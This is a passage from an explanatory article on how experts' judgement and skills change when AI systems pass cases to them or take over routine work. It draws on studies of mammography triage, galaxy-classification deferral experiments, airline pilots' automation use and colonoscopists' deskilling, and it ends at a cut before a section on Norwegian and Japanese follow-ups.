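Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists were learning to read with the AI, and perhaps trusted it more as they found out which recalled women had cancer. The growing gap in detection fits that explanation but could also be due to chance.

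False recalls fell equally in both groups. The same 16 radiologists read for both, rolling a die before each session to decide which. This made the comparison of the two methods fair, but it makes lasting changes in the readers hard to detect. If sessions with AI changed the radiologists' thresholds, the change could have carried over into sessions without it, as happened between blocks in Wolfe's skin-mark experiment, and the difference between the groups would not show it. The fall could just as well have had an ordinary cause, such as a different mix of women in the final months.

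The studies also can't show whether radiologists lose their skill with easy exams, because radiologists in all three programmes kept reading them. Swedish and German radiologists still read every low-risk exam at least once. If the 44% cut were spread evenly, a Swedish radiologist who read 5,000 exams a year would read about 2,800, and most of those would still be easy. The drop matters for programmes that set minimum reading volumes.

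Under the standard strategy in Córdoba, two radiologists still read the 19,917 exams that the AI had cleared, so the researchers knew about the 11 cancers among them. A programme that dropped the standard readings would learn of such cancers only when women developed symptoms or came back for their next screening two years later. By that next screening, its radiologists would have gone two years without reading that kind of exam, and no trial has tested how well they would do if the AI failed and they had to read every exam again.

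## Galaxy images passed on by a deferral algorithm

In the screening programmes, radiologists' case mix changed at the same time as they began to see the AI's scores and marks, so the effects are hard to separate. Pesenti and colleagues isolated the effect of case mix in an experiment published in August 2026. They told 226 volunteers that an AI had passed 150 galaxy images on to them, and gave each group a different proportion of two types of galaxy. When nearly all the images were of one type, people made more mistakes on that type and fewer on the other. They had become more inclined to give the rare answer, whereas baggage searchers with feedback had become more inclined to give the common one.

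### How an algorithm learns what to pass on

A rule-out device in breast screening clears every exam below a cut-off that somebody has chosen. A learning-to-defer system works out from data which cases to pass on. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel introduced the name in *Predict Responsibly*, where they proposed that a model should be able to answer "pass" and that its training should take account of the person who decides next. The usual aim is to make this total as small as possible:

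team errors = cases the AI keeps and gets wrong + cases it passes on and the person gets wrong

Pesenti and colleagues tested three methods. Selective prediction sends people the cases where the AI is least confident, and usually ignores how well a person would do on them. Another method, comparing confidences, uses a second model, trained on people's past answers, to estimate how likely a person is to be right about each case. The AI passes a case to a person when that estimate is higher than its confidence in its own answer.

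The third method, the realizable surrogate, trains the classifier and the deferral rule together. Finding the best pair can take an impractical amount of computation even for simple models. The method therefore minimises a formula that is easier to optimise, which leads to a perfect pair whenever one exists.

These methods can leave people with very different work. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) used an AI's confidence to choose which wildlife camera photos to pass on to volunteers, who judged correctly whether a photo contained an animal only about 60% of the time. *Human-AI Collaboration* (Hemmer, Westphal and colleagues, 2023) compared AI and human confidence on distorted photos of objects. People correctly named 84% of the objects in the photos passed on to them, compared with 67% in a random selection. An AI that accounts for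 what people are good at may therefore give them cases that are easier than average for them, even if those cases are hard for the AI.

### Why people get more of the rare classes

An AI that has seen few examples of a class has had less chance to learn what they look like. Even if it has learned to recognize a rare class and a common class equally well, it will be less confident about images from the rare class, because it has also learned that any given image probably belongs to the common one.

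Suppose 10% of the training images belong to a rare class, and the AI passes on any image that it can't assign to either class with at least 90% confidence. An image that looks equally typical of both classes has a 90% chance of belonging to the common class, so the AI keeps it. To assign an image to the rare class with the same confidence, the AI needs evidence that is 81 times as likely in that class as in the common one, and few images provide it.

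If this AI has a d′ of 2, it passes on 73% of the rare images and 16% of the common ones. From a stream of 1,000 images, people receive 73 rare and 142 common images, so the rare class makes up 34% of their work instead of 10%. The AI also wrongly assigns 16 rare images to the common class, and no one checks them.

The queue can be even more lopsided if the AI's training data differ from the cases it handles in use. If the two classes were equally common in use, 82% of the images the same AI passed to people would come from the class that was rare in training.

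Pesenti and colleagues looked for this effect in galaxy images, online posts labelled for hate speech, and small photos of everyday objects. When the AI decided every case itself, it was right on about 82% of the galaxies, 87% to 88% of the posts and 92% of the objects. With all three methods, changing the balance of classes in the training data changed the mix of cases passed on. The researchers concluded that standard methods may pass on a disproportionate share of the rarer classes.

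Bondi's wildlife photos may show the same thing. Out of about 150,000 test photos, the AI passed on 603 with animals and 694 without. About seven in ten photos from these cameras are empty because heat or wind triggered the camera. If that was also true of the test photos, the odds that a photo contained an animal were about twice as high among those the AI passed on as in the full set.

### Early experiments with delegated images

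Before the galaxy study, researchers had mostly asked whether it matters if people know an AI has passed them a case. Bondi and colleagues showed 198 people 80 deferred photos each, half of which contained an animal. Some photos came with a note that the AI had deferred, some with the AI's uncertain prediction, some with both and some with neither. People classified 58.4% of photos correctly when they saw no message and 61.9% when they saw only the deferral note. Bondi and colleagues suggest that people concentrated harder when they knew a photo was difficult.

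Showing people the AI's prediction made them less accurate on average. When the AI was right, they tended to agree with it even without seeing its prediction, so the prediction could mainly change their minds when it was wrong. When they saw only the prediction, they correctly judged 41.9% of the photos that the AI had misjudged, which is worse than guessing. But the experiment used only deferred photos and everyone saw the same mix, so the results show the effects of the messages, not of the case mix.

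Hemmer and colleagues divided 196 people into three groups and had each person name the objects in 20 photos. One group saw randomly chosen photos, and the other two saw photos that an AI had delegated to them. People who knew about the delegation got 84.5% right, and those who didn't know got 83.7% right. Hemmer and colleagues concluded that delegation improves people's performance, partly by making them more confident in their abilities.

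The evidence does not support that conclusion, because the groups saw different photos. The AI had chosen photos that it expected people to recognise, so people would probably have done well on them without any delegation. Easier photos could also explain the higher confidence. The dataset already included answers to the same photos from 145 earlier workers, which would have been a fairer baseline. The two groups with delegated photos can be compared directly, and knowing about the delegation made no significant difference to their scores.

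Knowing that an AI has withheld a prediction can also shift a person's decision threshold. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested clinicians with an AI that withheld its less reliable predictions. Clinicians made significantly more false-negative errors when they knew that the AI was withholding a prediction. Pesenti and colleagues gave all their groups the same message about deferral, so the message cannot explain the differences between those groups.

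### When nine galaxies in ten are the same type

The galaxy images came from Galaxy Zoo, an online project in which volunteers sort telescope images. Smooth galaxies fade gradually in every direction from their centre, while non-smooth ones have visible structure, such as spiral arms or a bar. Pesenti and colleagues treated the volunteers' majority answer as correct.

Participants saw six examples each of smooth and non-smooth galaxies and did four practice trials. They then classified 150 images with no feedback. One group had 75 images of each type, another had 135 smooth and 15 non-smooth, and the third had the reverse. All groups' images came from the same two pools, so the common type was no harder to recognise in one group than in another. Nobody told the participants what proportions to expect.

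The table shows the average results. The 78% and 65% for non-smooth galaxies are derived from the groups' overall accuracy, and d′ and c are rough estimates from the group averages. A lower c means people answered "non-smooth" more readily.

| Images seen | Smooth galaxies right | Non-smooth galaxies right | All images right | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 smooth, 75 non-smooth | 72% | 78% | 75% | 1.4 | −0.09 |
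| 135 smooth, 15 non-smooth | 62% | 86% | 65% | 1.4 | −0.39 |
| 15 smooth, 135 non-smooth | 79% | 65% | 66% | 1.2 | +0.21 |

People's thresholds moved by about 0.3 standard deviations towards whichever answer was rare. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, d′ was the same as in the balanced group, so people were just as good at telling the types apart. In the group with mostly non-smooth galaxies, d′ was slightly lower, but a difference that small could be due to chance or to combining data from people with different thresholds, which tends to make d′ look lower than it is.

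The fall in overall accuracy from 75% to about 65% is therefore a misleading measure of people's ability. It fell because people did worse on the type that made up nine-tenths of their images. If both types counted equally, the groups would have scored 75%, 74% and 72%. Pesenti's own analysis, which compared the groups in much this way, found no significant difference between them.

The average person in the group with mostly smooth galaxies called 51 of the 135 smooth ones non-smooth. At the balanced group's error rates, they would have misclassified 38 smooth galaxies and recognised about one fewer of the 15 non-smooth ones. Someone who answered "smooth" every time would have classified 90% of the images correctly, and Pesenti and colleagues had offered a bonus to the most accurate participants.

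Outside the laboratory, the same shift towards the rare answer could be useful if one retained case in ten is a cancer and missing it is much worse than a false alarm. It could be harmful if nine in ten are positive, as can happen when an AI filters out nearly all the normal chest X-rays, because the rare answer is then "normal" and the expert would miss more positive cases. Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, criticise research on deferral for neglecting that some errors are worse than others.

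### Do people expect the answers to alternate?

Pesenti and colleagues tentatively attribute the result to the test-taker's effect. Students taking a multiple-choice test often become suspicious when the correct answer seems to be "B" several times in a row, and may change an answer to break the streak. Someone who has called ten galaxies smooth might similarly start to think a non-smooth one is due.

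People's answers were more evenly divided than the images. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, 43% of the answers were "non-smooth", although only 10% of the images were. With the balanced group's error rates, 33% of the answers would have been "non-smooth". In the group with mostly non-smooth galaxies, 39% of the answers were "smooth", compared with the 27% expected from the balanced group's error rates.

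To test their explanation, Pesenti and colleagues looked at the trials in which a person switched from their previous answer. In the two lopsided groups, the odds that the switch was right fell with each additional time the person had repeated the previous answer, by about 8% in the group with mostly smooth galaxies and 5% in the other. The odds did not fall in the balanced group.

However, this pattern would appear even if people paid no attention to their previous answers. In the group with mostly smooth galaxies, "smooth" answers were right about 98% of the time, and "non-smooth" answers only 20%. Long streaks consisted mostly of "smooth" answers, so they usually ended with a switch to "non-smooth", which was usually wrong. After a single answer, more of the switches were to "smooth", which was usually right.

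If a person with that group's error rates judged every image independently, 64% of their switches would be right after a single answer, 43% after five identical answers and 27% after ten. In the balanced group, each answer was right about three-quarters of the time, so the length of the streak would not affect how often switches were right. Pesenti's analysis accounted for the person, the image and the group, but not for which answer the person switched to.

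The same data would allow a better test. If people expect the answers to alternate, they should be more likely to call a given galaxy non-smooth after ten "smooth" answers than after two. Without that evidence, the test-taker's effect is only one possible explanation for the shift.

### A wider idea of the rare type

Pesenti and colleagues found that people were more accurate on the rare class, and they say prevalence effects would do the opposite. That is true of the low-prevalence effect, but prevalence-induced concept change, which appears mainly when people get no feedback, would produce the result they found. As non-smooth galaxies become rare, people should start to count faint irregularities as structure and classify more borderline galaxies as non-smooth.

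Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025), in *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, note that concept change is most reliable when a category has no clear boundary, as with the colour blue. Results are less consistent for clearer categories. Of three studies where people judged whether two photos showed the same face, one found such a change, another found a small one and the third found none. Smoothness in galaxies is more like blueness, because it is a matter of degree and the correct answer is itself decided by majority vote.

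The shift was also large compared with some earlier results. When melanomas were rare, Wolfe's online volunteers who judged skin marks without feedback shifted their threshold in the same direction, but not significantly. However, the galaxy study used more extreme proportions.

Both explanations start from a person's own lopsided answers. *When experience does not promote expertise*, a study of security professionals who check identity documents, notes this about concept change. But a test-taker reacts to the last few answers, while concept change alters where a person draws the line between the categories. Concept change should mainly affect borderline galaxies, whatever the person answered just before.

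Accuracy did not change significantly between the first, second and last 50 images, so the shift must have appeared early. Unlike the people in the original concept-change experiments, the galaxy participants did not start with a balanced mix. But they had just seen six examples of each type, which may have led them to expect equal numbers, and that expectation could have affected their answers from the start. Repeating the study with nine smooth examples for every non-smooth one would show how much the examples mattered.

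Pesenti and colleagues suggest telling people that the cases an AI passes on may be unevenly distributed. Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe describe an experiment in which people judged blood cells without feedback but knew the base rate for each set of images. Both experts and novices leaned towards the more common answer. Telling the galaxy participants that 90% of their images were smooth might therefore improve their overall accuracy, but they would probably miss more of the non-smooth ones. If the rare class is the dangerous one, the harm from those extra misses could outweigh the benefit of better overall accuracy.

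### Why the radiologists moved the other way

Al-Bazzaz and colleagues also gave people an unusual mix of cases without feedback, but their Stockholm radiologists became more willing to give the answer that had become more common. This seems to contradict the galaxy study, although cancer had only gone from very rare to half of the cases, so neither answer was in the majority.

Both results could be explained if people expected equal numbers of each type of case, as they often do in a test. The original readers' decisions would recall 31% of the women on the Stockholm list, while the study radiologists recalled 57%, which is closer to half. If the radiologists assumed that about half the cases would be positive, they would have lowered their threshold even if they hadn't noticed any change in the base rate. The galaxy participants may have made the same assumption, but for them it was badly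 wrong. This is speculative, because neither study asked people what proportions they expected.

Other differences could matter too:

- Radiologists arrive with years of experience of how rare cancer is, while the galaxy participants had no reason to expect any particular proportion.
- Radiologists can be sure of an obvious tumour without feedback, but a borderline galaxy offers no such confirmation.
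- The radiologists' two possible errors have very different consequences in the clinic, whereas calling a smooth galaxy non-smooth is no worse than the reverse.
- The Stockholm study differed from the clinic in more than its base rate, whereas Pesenti and colleagues assigned people to groups at random and gave them all the same task.

Because of the last difference, the galaxy study is the better evidence that case mix alone can move a threshold, but it is weaker evidence about which way an expert's threshold would move. A radiologist who reads the exams left by a rule-out device knows that most come from healthy patients, and is unlikely to expect cancer in half of them.

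An expert with an established threshold might not adjust it at all. In the experiment by Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe, 12 novices first judged blood cells with feedback, and by the end of this phase only 20% of the cells were cancerous. The feedback then stopped and the base rate rose to 50%. Over the next 120 cells, the novices showed no sign of adjusting the strict threshold they had learned. This experiment resembles routing more closely than the galaxy study does, because the base rate rose after people had become used to a lower one. If radiologists reacted the same way, they would miss the extra cancers that a lower threshold could find, and the consistent-behaviour assumption would be roughly right about their thresholds.

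The galaxy result probably applies best to people who receive an unfamiliar queue, don't know what proportions to expect and seldom learn whether they were right. Content moderators and people who label data for AI companies often work this way. The size of the shift is uncertain even for them, because the researchers chose the 90% and 10% proportions to match earlier search experiments, and a real deferral system may produce a milder imbalance.

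The participants were also members of the public who earned £1.20 for about ten minutes' work, with only a small bonus at stake. A professional who handled the same kind of queue for months might learn its proportions from colleagues, appeals or later test results, and adjust. Over those months, the professional could also become less skilled at judging the cases that had become rare, which a ten-minute experiment cannot detect.

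## Airline pilots and the skills the autopilot took over

Airline pilots work alongside automation throughout their careers, so studying them can reveal effects that a ten-minute experiment can't. They use automation for about 90% of flight time, according to an estimate in *Enhanced FAA Oversight Could Reduce Hazards* (2016), an audit by the US Department of Transportation's Office of Inspector General. They fly by hand mostly during take-off and landing, but they must be ready to take over whenever the automation fails or does something unexpected. Experts who pass their easy cases to an AI likewise become the fallback for routine work that the AI can't handle.

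### Why the fallback gets the hardest moments

Bainbridge (1983) explained in *Ironies of Automation* why this role is so difficult. Her main examples were industrial plant operators, but she also drew on cockpit research. Her argument starts with designers who see people as unreliable and automate everything they can. The operator keeps the tasks they could not automate, and also has to watch the automatic system and take over if it goes wrong.

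Taking over requires skills that the operator no longer practises. An experienced operator can move a plant to a new setting smoothly, with few adjustments. An operator who is out of practice misjudges the size and timing of each adjustment, and the plant's output swings above and below the target. This makes it hard to tell whether the swings come from a fault in the plant or from the operator's own clumsy control.

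Knowledge fades too, because people recall most easily what they use often. Operators learn how an industrial plant behaves mainly by controlling it and seeing what happens, which classroom teaching can't replace. Bainbridge worried that the first people to supervise automated plants were relying on skills they had learned by running plants by hand, and that their successors would never acquire those skills.

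Even a skilled operator needs to know what the plant is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for this. Someone who takes over because of an alarm may have to act before they understand the plant's state. The plant is also probably behaving abnormally, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has less because of a lack of practice. "Taking away the easy parts" of a job can therefore make the difficult parts harder.

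Watching the machine does not solve the problem. Bainbridge cited research showing that even highly motivated people can't keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happens. Some plants made operators write down readings at intervals to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

Bainbridge argued from scattered evidence and did not measure how much skill operators had lost. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a later review of three fields, concluded that technology had become faster and more reliable but the problems remained.

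### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested the idea on 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots from US airlines. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flight hours, mostly in highly automated aircraft. Each spent about five hours in a NASA simulator, flying into Memphis, an airport that was new to most of them. A second pilot, who worked for the researchers, carried out tasks on request but gave no advice and pointed out no problems.

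The pilots first followed a programmed route with three levels of help. In one version the autopilot flew the aircraft. In another the pilots moved the controls themselves, following instructions from a display called the flight director. In the third they had neither and flew by the basic instruments.

Their hand-flying held up fairly well. During the arrival, they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed in 8% of cases with the autopilot, 23% with only the flight director and 15% with neither. These differences were not statistically significant. The pilots had more trouble with the missed approach, in which a pilot abandons a landing and climbs away. In one of the two hand-flown versions, they missed 12 of 32 assigned speeds, compared with 2 of 32 in the other.

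The researchers then took away the flight management computer, which normally tracks the aircraft's position and moves it from one stage of the route to the next. The pilots had to navigate with radio beacons instead. All but one tuned the beacon correctly and all but one reached it, so they had not forgotten how to use the equipment. But only one of the 16 pilots made no navigation errors. Seven misjudged where they should abandon the landing, six flew the wrong heading afterwards and three descended below the minimum safe altitude. Four failed to begin a descent to an altitude they had just read aloud from the chart.

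Without automation, pilots have to work out the aircraft's position and route in their heads and keep revising both during the flight. Casner told Inside Science that this was "flat-out intellectual work".

In the last part of the test, the researchers secretly switched off the system that warns of instrument failures, then introduced three of them.

| Failure | Pilots who remarked on it | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed it | Result |
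|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot's altimeter lagged | 16 of 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed from their altitude |
| Pilot's heading indicator was off | 15 of 16 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 of 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 set off the stall warning |

Nearly every pilot noticed that something was wrong, but many then responded poorly. Five pilots never compared the faulty altimeter with the working ones, and all five strayed from their altitude. Seven of the 11 who did compare them also strayed. In the airspeed failure, half the pilots set off the stall warning at least four times, and one did so 13 times.

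The study can't show how much skill these pilots had lost, because nobody had given them the same tests earlier in their careers and there was no comparison group that flew without automation. Casner and colleagues inferred a loss from the pilots' reports of thorough early training. The pilots' navigation skills may also have been weaker than their hand-flying partly because they got less practice, as well as because thinking skills fade faster. Every pilot still flew by hand on some take-offs and landings, and 11 of the 16 said they at least sometimes switched off the autopilot to stay in practice, but none practised navigating by beacon alone.

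### Pilots whose minds wandered

About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots whether they were thinking about the task at hand, the flight more generally or something else. They were thinking about something else 20% of the time with the flight management computer and 5% of the time without it.

Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (correlation 0.56) and set off more stall warnings during the airspeed failure (correlation 0.76). Both figures are imprecise because there were only 16 pilots. The true value of the navigation-error correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.8.

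Casner and colleagues suggest that some pilots maintain their navigation skills by using the time automation frees up to follow what the computer is doing, while others think about something else. That is plausible, but easily distracted pilots might make more errors in any test, even if they had lost no skill. To separate these explanations, researchers would need to train some pilots to follow the automation closely and test them again months later.

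Recent practice was a poor predictor of how well pilots performed. How often they flew by hand was not significantly associated with their errors during the arrival or approach. Seven pilots said they at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's regular refresher training, but they did no better than the others on any of the three failures. Casner and colleagues suspect that such training covers a few familiar faults and does not prepare pilots for others.

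### How fast unused skills fade, and how fast they return

The pattern among airline pilots resembles earlier findings about people who stopped practising altogether. In 1971 Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots in instrument flying, stopped them from flying for four months and tested them again. The pilots had retained their control of the aircraft well, but they remembered procedures considerably less well than before.

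*A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023) summarises a 1998 meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, which combined 189 results from 53 articles on many kinds of skill. People lost almost nothing within a day of training, but after more than a year without practice their performance had fallen by about 1.3 to 1.4 standard deviations, enough to take an average trainee down to roughly the level of the bottom tenth. Performance fell by 1.15 standard deviations on cognitive tasks and 0.75 on physical ones.

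*Factors Influencing Knowledge and Skill Decay in Organizational Training*, a later meta-analysis, also found greater losses with longer disuse and heavier cognitive demands.

The largest and most recent analysis, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), combined 1,344 results from 457 reports. It covered only skills that involve movement, from surgery to flying. Without practice, people lost half of their gains in accuracy after about six and a half months and half of their gains in speed after about 13 months. So physical skills fade too, though pilots with thousands of hours of experience may keep theirs longer than the trainees in most of these studies.

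There is the least data on the long gaps that matter most at work. In Tatel's earlier version of the analysis, nearly half of the gaps between training and testing were shorter than a week, and only 14 of 493 were longer than a year.

People relearn a skill faster than they first learned it, and early studies of juggling and typing found that they needed much less practice. In one of the earliest, published in 1906, the psychologist Swift practised typing for 50 days, stopped for just over two years, and then retrained himself over 11 days. Fast relearning helps only if people have time to practise. Tatel points out that someone giving emergency resuscitation needs to do the first chest compressions well, without a warm-up. Many studies average the first attempt with later ones, so they probably understate how badly people do when they suddenly need a skill.

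Occasional practice seems to slow the loss of skill. Tatel found that accuracy, but not speed, lasted better when people had some chance to use a skill between training and testing. Even an earlier test could serve as practice.

### Hand flying and simulator sessions

Bainbridge had proposed that operators should control the plant by hand for a short time in every shift, or practise on a simulator if that was impractical. Aviation uses both methods. In January 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issued a safety alert encouraging airlines to give pilots more chances to fly by hand. Six months later an Asiana Airlines jet crashed short of the runway in San Francisco after its crew misunderstood the automation and let the aircraft get too slow. In November the FAA published a rule to strengthen training in manual flying and monitoring, but gave airlines until 2019 to comply.

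The Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General found in 2016 that the FAA had not checked whether its alert had led to more hand flying, and had no way to measure how often pilots flew by hand. PBS's *Report government not ensuring airline pilots skills are sharp* adds that two of the nine airlines the auditors visited discouraged hand flying in normal conditions. The audit also cites a 2010 study in which pilots flew well below FAA standards, averaging 3.2 for take-offs and 2.4 for holding patterns (the loops that aircraft fly while waiting to land) on a scale where they needed a 4 to pass. These results are less reassuring about manual flying than Casner's, although a holding pattern also requires a pilot to keep track of position.

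The FAA's current non-binding guidance, *Flightpath Management* (2022), recommends that pilots at least periodically fly an entire departure and arrival by hand, and sometimes perhaps the whole flight. It warns airlines against setting quotas, such as ten hours of hand flying a month, unless validated scientific evidence supports them.

Simulator training is compulsory and includes hand-flying the aircraft after an engine failure, recovering from a stall and coping with the loss of reliable airspeed readings. That last failure set off stall warnings for 15 of Casner's pilots. However, the FAA acknowledges that pilots know many of the standard exercises so well that these may not measure their underlying skill. It recommends surprising pilots and using longer exercises in which they must plan and communicate as well as steer. Bainbridge had already pointed out that nobody can simulate a fault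 that nobody has thought of, so training has to teach general strategies.

The evidence that these measures work is mostly indirect. The FAA based its advice on studies of accidents and incidents, not on a comparison of pilots who practised in different ways. Research on skill decay supports regular practice in general, but the pilots in Casner's study who had practised with puzzling readings did no better than the rest. That result is weak evidence against simulator sessions because it relies on 16 pilots' own accounts of their training, but it does suggest that rehearsing a familiar list of faults may not be enough.

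### Where the comparison with routing breaks down

If the software failed, a radiologist whose AI clears most normal mammograms could face much the same problem as a pilot. A pilot can watch the autopilot work, but a radiologist never sees an exam that a rule-out device has cleared. If Casner and colleagues are right that following the automation preserves thinking skills, routing removes that protection. A pilot who loses too much speed also feels the controls shake, while a radiologist gets no warning of a cancer in a cleared exam.

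In other ways the radiologist is better off. Radiologists still practise reading mammograms on the exams they retain, which are often harder, so the figures for people who stopped using a skill completely probably overstate their loss. A screening clinic could also postpone some readings for a few days while its radiologists practised on old exams with known results. Since people relearn quickly, this might restore much of the lost skill. A pilot in the air or a baggage screener with a queue of passengers can't stop to practise.

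The rates of decay do not transfer directly either. Reading an X-ray involves hardly any movement, and Tatel excluded visual search tasks from the analysis for that reason. The results for cognitive tasks are a closer match, but few of them cover gaps of a year or more. Studies of doctors would be more useful, such as those of colonoscopists who worked with an AI and then without it.

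## Colonoscopists working without AI after getting used to it

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a flexible camera through the large bowel and inspects the lining, mostly while pulling the camera back out. The main aim is to find and remove adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Clinics judge doctors by their adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which they find at least one adenoma. AI software analyses the camera's video and marks possible growths on the screen.

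Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after four Polish clinics installed AI software in late 2021. The 19 doctors had an average of almost 28 years' experience, and each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. The clinics were taking part in a trial, so the software came on automatically on some dates and stayed off on others. The dates when it was off showed how well doctors did without AI after getting used to it. The study left out the first 100 examinations at each clinic after the installation.

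| Period | Patients | Adenoma detection rate |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before the AI arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

In colonoscopies done without AI, the adenoma detection rate fell by 6.0 percentage points (confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for differences between the patients, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times what they had been (0.53 to 0.89). From a starting rate of 28.4%, the adjusted odds correspond to a fall to about 21.5% (17% to 26%).

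The doctors found advanced adenomas at the same rate as before, about 0.06 per examination. These adenomas are the most likely to become cancer, so the missed growths may have been mostly minor. But only about 90 advanced adenomas were found in total, too few to rule out a fall of nearly half in that rate.

Budzyń and Romańczyk told GI & Hepatology News that the drop "points to a genuine change in behavior". Later, in a reply to critics written with a co-author, they called the study hypothesis-generating.

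### Did the doctors change, or the patients?

A detection rate depends on how many patients have an adenoma as well as on the doctors' sensitivity, and nobody knows how many adenomas the doctors missed. The study also reports no false-alarm rate, so it cannot distinguish a more conservative threshold from a weaker ability to spot adenomas.

After the software arrived, the trial randomly assigned which dates had AI, but this does not help with the main comparison. Every clinic got the software, so there is no group of doctors who went without it over the same months to compare against. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, adds that it is unclear whether all the later patients without AI were assigned to that group at random.

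The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also younger, with a median age of 59 instead of 62. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age only by splitting patients at 60. A finer adjustment would probably not have changed much. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found in a Norwegian study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, that every five years of age raised the odds of finding a polyp by about a fifth. At that rate, being three years younger would lower the odds by about 10%, but the odds in Poland fell by about 30%.

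Workload is a more serious problem. The clinics did 795 eligible examinations in the first period and 1,382 in the second. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that busier, more tired doctors might have found fewer adenomas (Science Media Centre, *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*).

The doctors' total workload may have grown much less than those numbers suggest. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, and the clinics gave the freed appointments to patients on the waiting list. The study counted only diagnostic examinations, not the screening examinations they replaced.

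But the suspension changed the doctors' case mix within weeks of the AI's arrival. People from the waiting list may have had fewer adenomas than earlier patients of the same age and sex with the same symptoms. The clinics' records lacked a reason for referral for 37% of patients. Pedersen and colleagues say that screening patients have more adenomas than others. If so, losing them would also have made adenomas rarer across all the doctors' work. The baggage experiments suggest that this rarity alone could have made the doctors more conservative.

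The results on AI-on dates give some support to the idea that the patients had changed. In an earlier randomised trial, the same software raised the detection rate by about 20%. With the same patients and equally good doctors, it should have raised the Polish rate from 28.4% to about 34%, but the doctors found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients. A 20% improvement would produce that rate if the doctors would have found adenomas in about 21% of these later patients without AI, which is close to the actual 22.4% on AI-off dates. A change in the patients could therefore explain both results without any change in the doctors.

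Budzyń and colleagues instead take the same numbers to mean that the AI made up for only part of what the doctors had lost. They also think earlier trials may have exaggerated AI's benefits because doctors in the comparison groups had got worse too. Zhou cites a pooled analysis of 44 trials, in which the average detection rate was 44.7% with AI and 36.7% without, and replies that the claim about the trials is hard to support without checking whether the doctors in each comparison group had been using AI.

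The number of adenomas per patient also fits a change in the patients slightly better than a decline in the doctors' performance. If doctors had overlooked more adenomas at random, they would have found fewer in the patients where they found any. By a rough calculation, the average in those patients should have fallen from 1.9 to about 1.6 or 1.7 as the detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, but it stayed at 1.9. However, the margin of error is large enough to hide such a fall, and doctors who were careless throughout some examinations would not have caused one.

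The drop was also uneven. The five women's detection rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, and the 14 men's fell from 25.2% to 22.4%. At their earlier rates, the doctors would have found adenomas in about 40 more of the later patients, and the five women account for about 26 of those. Clinics that started with higher rates also saw larger drops. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that this could be regression to the mean, since an unusually good three months is likely to be followed by a more ordinary three. That can explain whose rates fell most, but not why the group's average fell, because nobody chose these doctors for their high rates.

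### Leaning on an aid and losing practice

If the doctors did get worse, it may be because they had come to rely on the AI. Budzyń and colleagues propose that doctors who regularly have AI help become "less motivated, less focused, and less responsible" when they work without it. They cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes moved less across colonoscopy videos when AI was marking the polyps. In a letter about the Polish study, Levartovsky and Kopylov describe this as waiting for the AI's marks instead of searching the bowel systematically.

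On days without AI, the doctors knew that it would not mark anything for them. They would have missed more adenomas only if they had carried over the habit of waiting for its marks from the other days. Such a habit differs from automation bias because the AI made no suggestions to follow on those days.

With skill decay, a doctor may look hard for an adenoma and still not recognise it, whereas a doctor who relies on an aid is still able to find it but does not look hard enough.

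The Polish doctors had little opportunity to lose their skill through lack of practice. They did 648 eligible examinations without AI in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and still inspected the bowel themselves when using AI. Osmani also doubted that doctors with decades of experience could lose a skill in three months, and thought they might have changed their habits instead.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter with the same title as the study, suggest a third possibility, which they call skill reallocation. With an AI to point out polyps, doctors may spend less effort on watching every frame and more on exposing hidden parts of the bowel or judging what a growth is. They consider this harmless as long as clinics make sure that doctors can still manage without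 the AI.

Researchers could tell these explanations apart by reminding doctors to search properly. Doctors who had only stopped looking hard should improve immediately, while those who had lost skill would need practice. Leaning on the AI should also appear soon after it arrives, whereas loss of skill should get worse over months of disuse. The time a doctor spends withdrawing the camera would be a simple measure of effort, but Budzyń and colleagues had no data on it.

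A laboratory experiment shows how quickly people can do worse after losing an aid. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), 168 people answered reading-comprehension questions, and about half of the people had an AI that the researchers later took away. On the last three questions, which everyone answered alone, the people who had used AI got 76% right and the others 89%. The AI group also skipped more questions. They are very unlikely to have lost their reading skills so quickly, so reduced effort is a likely cause. But the other group had just had more practice answering such questions alone, which could explain part of the difference. People in an experiment can also skip a question without consequences, while a doctor who stops looking may miss a cancer.

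### Follow-ups in Norway and Japan

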